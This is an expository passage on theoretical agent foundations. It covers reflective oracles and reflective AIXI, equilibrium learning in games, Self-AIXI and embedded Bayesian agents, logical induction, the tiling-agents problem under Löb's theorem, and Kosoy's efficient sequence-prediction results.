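The oracle's freedom also lets it handle machines that may never produce an output. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.3 and no for every $p$ above 0.5. In between, it might switch from yes to no at 0.42. Another machine can find this point by trying different values of $p$, and then treat the probabilities of 1 and 0 as 0.42 and 0.58. The oracle effectively divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, in the same way for every machine that queries it.

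### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all the environments that machines with access to a fixed reflective oracle can generate. The oracle fills in any missing probability. This class of environments includes every computable environment whose probabilities add up to one. Leike and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mixture over the class also belongs to it.

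The best policy for any of these environments can also run on a machine with the oracle. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the answer must be yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If they are equal, the oracle can answer either way, and either action is optimal. Exact ties, an obstacle to computing AIXI's policy, therefore cause no trouble here.

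*Reflective AIXI* is the agent that plans with this mixture. Its policy runs on a machine with the oracle, so any computable game whose players are reflective AIXI agents also runs on such a machine. For each player, the game and the other players together form an environment that is already among its hypotheses. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor proposed such an agent in 2015 but did not prove that its policy belongs to the class. The 2016 paper supplied the proof.

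### Approximating the oracle

The original proof that reflective oracles exist gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues show that a program can approach one in the limit. The program lists all possible queries and starts with rough answers to the first few. At stage 3, for example, it considers the first three queries and allows only multiples of 1/8 as the probability of a yes, which leaves $9^3 = 729$ candidates. It can test each candidate in finite time by running the machines in those queries for three steps and checking that their outputs don't contradict the answers.

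The next stage adds a fourth query, uses multiples of 1/16, and may change each earlier answer by at most 1/16. If a candidate has no consistent extension, the program goes back and tries another. The earlier existence theorem guarantees that at least one path through the candidates never ends. Since each stage has finitely many candidates, the program can return to each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge.

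A reflective oracle reports on the output of arbitrary machines, but it can't be used to decide whether programs stop. This limit helps explain why it is so easy to approximate. If the oracle could be used to decide this, a machine could use it to calculate what the oracle would answer about the machine itself, and then do the opposite without using randomness.

Reflective AIXI can therefore be limit computable, even though it always takes an exactly optimal action. Researchers have not shown that the original AIXI is limit computable, except in versions that may fall slightly short of the optimum.

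### Whether the players reach equilibrium

A grain of truth lets the agents learn to predict one another, but whether they also learn to play well depends on what they know at the start. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy.

| What the agents know | How they choose | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's policies | Optimally | A Nash equilibrium exists that is optimal even after moves nobody makes |
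| The game, which repeats, and everyone's past moves | Best reply to their beliefs | Play comes to resemble an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other agents | Best reply to their beliefs | They may never reach an equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other agents | Thompson sampling | The chance that each is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply approaches 1 |

The second result is Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, with its condition now met for a large class. The 2016 paper claimed that this followed immediately, but Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, write that it neither formulated nor proved the result fully correctly. Their later paper gives a proof and drops the earlier requirement that the players know the others are Bayesian. The result is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, yet in matching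 pennies the players come to randomise. They have to, because a deterministic best reply may not be in the class.

Leike and colleagues illustrate the third case with two agents who play matching pennies without knowing it. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But if both have dogmatic priors, under which any deviation leads to zero reward forever, neither ever tries. Their priors contain a grain of truth, which is enough to predict the opponent but not to discover what another policy would have earned.

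Thompson samplers get past this because they explore more. They don't need to know that other agents exist, since an opponent is part of the environment they are learning about. Wyeth and colleagues add the condition that the prior weights must sum to one. The usual weights of 2 to the power of minus the program length add up to less than one, so an agent drawing an environment at random might fail to get one. The guarantee also covers only situations that actually arise, and it doesn't ensure a good equilibrium, since permanent defection by both players is one equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

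### How the construction avoids earlier impossibility proofs

Several theorems had suggested that no interesting class could solve the problem. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, in many repeated games, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- For every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random policy gives at least some fixed probability.
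- Each player has a nearly best reply in the class.

The oracle's class violates the third condition. Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy that goes through a list of all the machines, one per cycle, and does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for that machine. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one takes an action in at least one cycle that the constructed policy would never take in that cycle.

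Wyeth and colleagues' answer to a 2001 theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young is less satisfying. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff in a game such as matching pennies. The two choices are then almost never worth exactly the same, so the players don't randomise, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so can't include arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle, through the way it fills in missing probabilities, can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two choices exactly equal in value. This answers the theorem, but the random play then depends on an oracle that balances the players' beliefs perfectly.

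### Everyone must use the same oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers to the same question. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each asks an oracle whether the other will probably keep left, then keeps to the side the oracle predicts. One reflective oracle could answer yes to both drivers, and another could answer no to both. If one driver consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, they crash, even though each oracle's answers are consistent.

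Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in general. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. People have limited computing power, so a chain of "she thinks that I think" must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. The assumption is harmless if an agent's world contains no other oracle users. The class includes all ordinary computable environments whichever oracle the agent has, so the agent can still learn about them.

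### Self-AIXI

An agent may also be uncertain about its own policy. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. Besides a mixture $\xi$ of environments, it has a mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following, and it updates both as the history grows. In each cycle it takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It therefore plans only one step ahead. Each choice improves a little on what it predicted, the improvement becomes part of the history, and $\zeta$ can learn to expect similar improvements later. Practical systems do something related when they train a network to imitate the results of an expensive search, so that the next search can be narrower.

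Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, but their proof relies on assumptions that are hard to meet. In the two-lever example, suppose that ten cycles are left and Self-AIXI is sure that it will pull L in all later cycles, whatever R gives. Trying R then has an expected total of $0.2 + 9 \times 0.4 = 3.8$, against 4.0 for L, so it pulls L, which confirms its prediction. AIXI would try R, with an expected total of 4.88, because it plans to keep pulling R if R gives 1. Self-AIXI would also keep pulling R if R gave 1, so its belief about itself is wrong, but it never discovers this because it never tries R.

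The 2023 proof requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The proof also assumes that the class over which $\zeta$ ranges contains Self-AIXI's own policy, but it doesn't construct such a class. This is another grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues independently solved it with reflective oracles, but their solution doesn't establish whether the off-policy condition holds.

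Kim and Lee avoid that condition by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability. They prove that this version eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, using nearly the same argument as for their own agent, AIQI. A random pull of R would correct the false belief in the example, but it would be fatal in environment C.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

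Self-AIXI's two mixtures are separate, so it learns nothing about its environment from its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues, a group mainly at Google that includes Hutter, merge them. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* has a single mixture $\rho$ over "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Like joint AIXI, it evaluates an action by the probability of each percept given that it has taken that action. These probabilities are well defined only if $\rho$ gives every history and action a positive probability, which the group calls a *grain of uncertainty*. The mixture meets this condition if it includes a universe that generates all actions and percepts at random.

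Joint AIXI's hypotheses do not include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues close this gap either with reflective oracles or with a new predictor, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, which they prove exists. Its hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself.

Their most striking claims concern play between similar agents. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, against an exact copy of itself. If the two choices are independent, defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. The embedded agent instead treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. Let $s$ be the probability it assigns to both making the same choice, whichever option it takes. Cooperating is then worth $3s$ and defecting $s + 4(1-s)$, so the agent cooperates if $s$ is greater than 2/3, and for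 an exact copy $s$ is close to 1.

The prior favors such beliefs. A program for a universe with two similar agents can describe them once and reuse the description, so it is shorter than a program that describes two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff-type prior always makes an agent's policy carry some information about its environment. The amount may be very small, however, and the agent in this example cooperates only when $s$ is above 2/3, so at 0.6 it still defects even though the connection is real.

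The argument for cooperation also assumes evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would reply that nothing the agent does now can affect the copy's choice, so defecting still gains 1. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it fits current language models, which estimate conditional probabilities of actions and observations together. The second reason concerns how such models predict, and doesn't settle which choice is rational.

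Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth provably converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. These beliefs needn't be true. If two agents always cooperate because each thinks that if it defected, the other would too, neither ever observes what happens when it defects. Under further conditions, the agents converge to an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they respond to the similarities that actually exist.

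### A problem that changed sides

In 2015, nobody knew how to write a program for playing against an equally powerful agent, even with unlimited computing power. The problem now has an unbounded solution, provided the agents share a reflective oracle and, if they don't know the game, explore enough. The solution changes AIXI's hypothesis class but keeps its Bayesian mixture and planning. This supports the expectation in *AIXI Agent foundations* that researchers can repair many of AIXI's limitations within the theory.

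The result doesn't cover everything people mean by embedded agency. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but considers it seriously limited because it is "still a computationally unbounded model of intelligence". Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include other agents with the same oracle, none of which ever runs short of time or memory. Wyeth and Hutter therefore find it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent builds a more capable version of itself, and that version builds another.

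## Problems that appear only when computing power is limited

Reflective AIXI can always finish a calculation before it acts. A person with a pencil and ten minutes can't work out the 87,653rd digit of π but may still have to bet on it, and 10 per cent is a sensible probability that the digit is a 7. Yudkowsky's test, which assumes unlimited computing power, doesn't cover how to arrive at that probability, because a big enough computer would work out the digit.

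### Uncertainty about calculations

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we haven't seen. We may be unsure of the output because a coin toss we didn't see determined the input. This is empirical uncertainty, which only an observation can settle. We may also have logical uncertainty, which we can settle by thinking alone, if the program computes a distant digit of π and we haven't had time to compute it ourselves.

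Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. Under its laws, if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. If the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, since a true mathematical statement follows from anything. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a box that contains a complicated contraption and drops a ball from one of two chutes. The theory allows doubt about which contraption is in the box, but it requires anyone who knows the contraption to know which chute the ball will come out of.

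One could ignore an implication until somebody proves it, but this doesn't tell anyone what to believe before the proof arrives. It is also easy to ask for too much. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no method can have all of the following properties, even with only a weak form of consistency:

- A program can approach its probabilities.
- It never becomes certain of a statement that nobody has proved or refuted.
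- It becomes certain of a true generalisation after checking all the instances.

Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive prior for mathematical statements in the same year, but no program can converge to it, even with unlimited running time. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the first two properties and give up the third.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 0.3 must buy and sell shares at 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. For example, on day $n$ it might publish every statement with a proof of at most $n$ characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

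A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing the prices so far. It must compute its strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, meaning in fewer steps than some fixed power of $n$. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no such trader exploits.

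Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's loss never exceeds $4.50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. If two unprovable statements cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once a proof appears that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10, whether one or both are true.

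Statements about prices could cause a paradox. If the price of "my price today is below 50 cents" is below 50 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy; otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Continuity makes it possible to find prices at which a given trader has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets such prices for it each day.

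Many guarantees follow from the criterion. Suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input $n$, the statement that the output is 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down, but proving it means running the program, which might take $2^n$ days. From some day onwards, a logical inductor gives the $n$th statement a probability close to 1 by day $n$. If it has learned the pattern by day 50, it is confident in the 50th statement about three trillion years before the program would finish. The criterion guarantees this because, if the newest statement kept costing less than 95 cents, a trader could buy each time it did and wait for the proof, making at least 5 cents each time and never risking more than a dollar.

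This also explains the 10 per cent. If no fast method can pick out places among π's very distant digits where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the inductor's probability for a 7 at those distant positions approaches 10 per cent, because a trader could profit in the long run by betting against any other probability. Nobody has proved this assumption about π.

In the limit, the prices satisfy the laws of probability and dominate the Solomonoff prior. But these guarantees apply only from some day onwards, and that day could be arbitrarily far away, so they can't be used to judge whether to trust today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

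The algorithm addresses a problem that only reasoners with limited computing power have, but it does not limit its own computing time. It is computable, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could calculate today's price for "my price today is below 50 cents" and determine whether the statement was true. If it was true, the trader could buy a share worth a dollar for less than 50 cents. If it was false, the trader could sell a worthless share for 50 cents or more. By waiting for each bet to pay out before placing the next, it would exploit the market. A logical inductor must therefore do more computing than any trader it guards against, much as AIXItl takes longer than the programs it runs.

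### A successor more capable than its designer

An agent that wants to build a more capable successor with the same goals can't rely on simulating it exactly, because the designer would need more computing power than the successor. If the successor thinks for a million steps before each action and could face a thousand situations, simulating it in all of them takes a billion steps. A designer that can run a billion steps has little reason to build a successor limited to a million.

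Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that if a designer can check what its successor would do in every situation, it already knows all the successor's actions, so the successor isn't smarter. An agent that builds something smarter than itself therefore has to approve it on general grounds. They compare a military drone, which engineers could verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an AI general that runs an entire war and is useful because it finds strategies nobody thought of.

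Formal proof looks like a suitable tool, since a proof can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose the designer acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms $T$ that the action is safe, and the successor follows the same rule. The designer doesn't know which proofs the successor will find, so it needs to know that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. For each statement $\varphi$ of the form "this action is safe", it has to prove

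$$\text{“}T \text{ proves } \varphi\text{”} \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi.$$

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that $T$ can prove this implication only if it can already prove $\varphi$. To see why, suppose $T$ proves the implication, and add the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. The assumption that $\varphi$ is false therefore contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

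The designer must again check actions one at a time. With stronger axioms, such as $T$ together with the claim that everything $T$ proves is true, it could approve a successor that uses $T$, but that successor could approve only agents with weaker axioms still. A designer that starts with ten such layers runs out of them after ten generations. The *tiling agents* problem is to find an agent that can approve successors with the same reasoning power indefinitely, like a pattern of identical tiles. Faster computers don't help, because Löb's theorem holds however long the agent searches for proofs.

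Real agents will rely mostly on probabilities, so the obstacle could be an artefact of formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of these difficulties carried over to early probabilistic logics, though there were partial solutions. Logical inductors avoid some of the trouble because they can become confident without a proof. They come to trust the axioms they reason from, and they trust their own future beliefs more than their present ones. These results are encouraging, but a logical inductor only assigns probabilities to statements and doesn't build anything. Trusting its own later beliefs about arithmetic is very different from letting another agent act.

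### When a solution is too easy

Simulation does solve the successor problem if the successor needn't be the more capable of the two. If researchers follow Yudkowsky's advice and turn whatever an easy solution left out into a requirement, the problems so far develop as follows:

| Problem | Easy solution | What it leaves out | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a distant digit of π | Calculate the digit | The bet is due before the calculation ends | Give a probability in the meantime |
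| Build a successor with the same goals | Simulate it in every situation | The successor should be more capable than its designer | Approve it without predicting each action |
| Approve a successor without predicting each action | Reason from stronger axioms than the successor's | Later generations need ever weaker axioms | Let the successor use axioms as strong as the designer's |

These requirements let researchers study some problems of limited agents without counting computation steps. In the last row, for example, both agents may search for proofs with no time limit.

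However, anyone can turn a solved problem into an unsolved one by adding requirements. For example, a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess, but no known method can do so within an hour on a laptop. The advice works only if the original problem gives a reason for each requirement, as it does for those in the table. Requirements can also be incompatible, as Sawin and Demski found for probabilities of mathematical statements. In that case, researchers need to decide which requirement to drop.

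### Putting the limit into the definition

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a programme for a mathematical theory of agents, starts from AIXI and treats limited computing power as the first problem to solve. Capping the length and running time of AIXI's programs makes the agent computable but still far too slow. Planning is fast if the environment has few states and the probabilities of moving between them are known, but an environment of 20 objects that can each be in 10 conditions has $10^{20}$ states.

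Kosoy wants a language between these extremes. One candidate builds environments only by combining parts that don't affect each other and by nesting processes that run on different time scales. Computing the best policy then takes time polynomial in the length of the description. But the language leaves out most of what happens when things do affect each other.

A limited agent should also expect the true environment to be missing from its list of hypotheses, because the world does far more computing than the agent can. Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses, which describe only part of the world, are meant for this situation. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes her earlier theorem that, for any countable family of such hypotheses meeting certain conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions almost surely converge to every true hypothesis in the family.

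Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, looks for a predictor that runs fast, has a proven limit on its mistakes, and becomes nearly perfect on a rich class of sequences without randomness. Solomonoff induction meets every requirement except speed. Neural networks are fast and seem to handle rich classes in practice, but they lack strong proven limits on their mistakes. Context-tree weighting is fast and has proven limits, but among sequences without randomness it often becomes nearly perfect only on those that repeat with a fixed period.

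Kosoy replaces Kolmogorov complexity with measures that a computer can work with. One is the size of the smallest *straight-line program*, a list of rules that each join shorter words into a longer one. For example, each stage of the Thue–Morse sequence, 0110 1001 1001 0110…, is the previous stage followed by a copy with the 0s and 1s swapped. The sequence never becomes periodic, but two rules are enough for each doubling, so about 40 rules produce the first million digits. Kosoy's predictor makes at most on the order of $m \log n$ mistakes on a sequence of length $n$ with a program of size $m$. For the first million Thue–Morse digits, $m \log n$ is a few thousand at most, however one counts the size.

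Other descriptions interleave words instead of joining them end to end. Zipping abc with xyz gives axbycz, and a *zipline program* builds a sequence by repeated zipping. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) uses equations that copy symbols from one set of evenly spaced positions to another, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) restricts zipline programs to regular layers.

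| Description of size $m$ | Mistakes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Joining words | Order of $m \log n$ | Order of $m \log n$ |
| Copying between evenly spaced positions | Order of $m \log n$ | No useful limit known |
| Zipping in layers, with a fixed choice of how many words to zip | About $m$, up to logarithmic factors | About $m$, up to logarithmic factors |
| Zipping without restrictions | No comparable limit known for a polynomial-time predictor | Open |

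In the third row, $m$ is the width of the widest layer. The layered descriptions cover fewer sequences than the copying equations but allow a much more efficient predictor. Kosoy leaves open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

The last row is easy with unlimited computing power. Any zipline program with 1,000 edges (one for each word or symbol that a rule zips) can be written in about 10,000 bits. A predictor that considers all such programs and predicts what most of the remaining ones predict makes at most about 10,000 mistakes on a sequence of 0s and 1s, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining programs. But the predictor may have to consider $2^{10{,}000}$ programs.

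Kosoy's fast predictor for copying equations might have come close to this, if every short zipline program had translated into a short list of equations. She had shown that the list is longer by a factor of at most the order of $n^{1/3}$. Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, lowers the limit to $2n^{1/4}$ and proves that no smaller power of $n$ will do. For a sequence of $10^{12}$ symbols, that is a factor of up to 2,000. A better guarantee will need a different predictor or a different argument. (Mayer reports that AI systems found the constructions and proofs, and that he had nearly all of them checked by the proof assistant Lean.)

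### Ciphers and passwords

If secure ciphers exist, no fast predictor can predict everything that a fast program can generate. With such a cipher, a short program can expand a 256-bit key into a long stream of binary digits that no fast method can tell from coin tosses. A fast predictor would keep getting about half the digits wrong, whereas Solomonoff induction would make at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the program and the key.

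*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) derives an efficient version of Solomonoff's method from the assumption that one can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. Such an estimate would also break the cipher, because the cipher's output has a short, fast program and coin tosses almost never do. If secure ciphers exist, then, any fast predictor with guarantees like Solomonoff's has to leave out some sequences that fast programs generate, so some restriction like the one Kosoy places on descriptions is necessary.

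None of the 2026 theorems covers an agent that acts. Kosoy illustrates why acting is harder with an environment that gives reward only after the agent enters a password. A 40-bit password adds only about 40 bits to the environment's description, and the agent can always try again. But each failure rules out just one password, so the agent needs about half a trillion attempts on average. A predictor that guessed the password one bit at a time, and saw the correct bit after each guess, would make at most 40 mistakes. A limit on an agent's losses therefore can't depend only on the length of the environment's description and whether the agent can try again. Faster hardware wouldn't change the number of attempts.

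### One test or several?

Unlimited computing power comes in degrees. A machine that can complete any finite calculation can compute any digit of π, but it may still be unable to determine whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because a search for a counterexample might never stop. An oracle that determines whether programs stop would settle that question. It might not settle whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, because that statement has the harder form "for all … there exists".

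Below the level of all programs, researchers have set many other limits:

| Rivals or hypotheses | Method that handles them all | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | Solomonoff induction | More than any program can do, except in the limit |
| Primitive recursive predictors | A "superpredictor" | A program outside that class |
| Polynomial-time traders | A logical inductor | More than polynomial time |
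| Policies of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps | AIXItl | About $t \cdot 2^l$ steps |
| Sequences with small straight-line programs | Kosoy's first predictor | Polynomial time |

The second row comes from *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026). Primitive recursive programs set each loop's number of repetitions before the loop starts, so they always finish, although some take an extremely long time.

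A universal predictor needs more computing power than the predictors it competes with because, by Putnam's construction, no predictor can learn to predict every sequence that takes about as much computing power to generate as the predictor itself uses. Kosoy's predictor runs in polynomial time only because its hypotheses are limited to straight-line programs, which cannot produce most of what polynomial-time programs can.

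It therefore makes more sense to treat "unlimited computing power" as a family of tests, which differ in what the computing power is large compared with. For the bet on π, that is the deadline, and for a successor, it is the successor. If nobody can write a program for a problem under one limit, tightening the limit won't help, but a program that works under one limit may be useless under a tighter one. Predicting the output of zipline programs passes the test with unlimited computing power, but nobody yet knows whether it passes with polynomial time.
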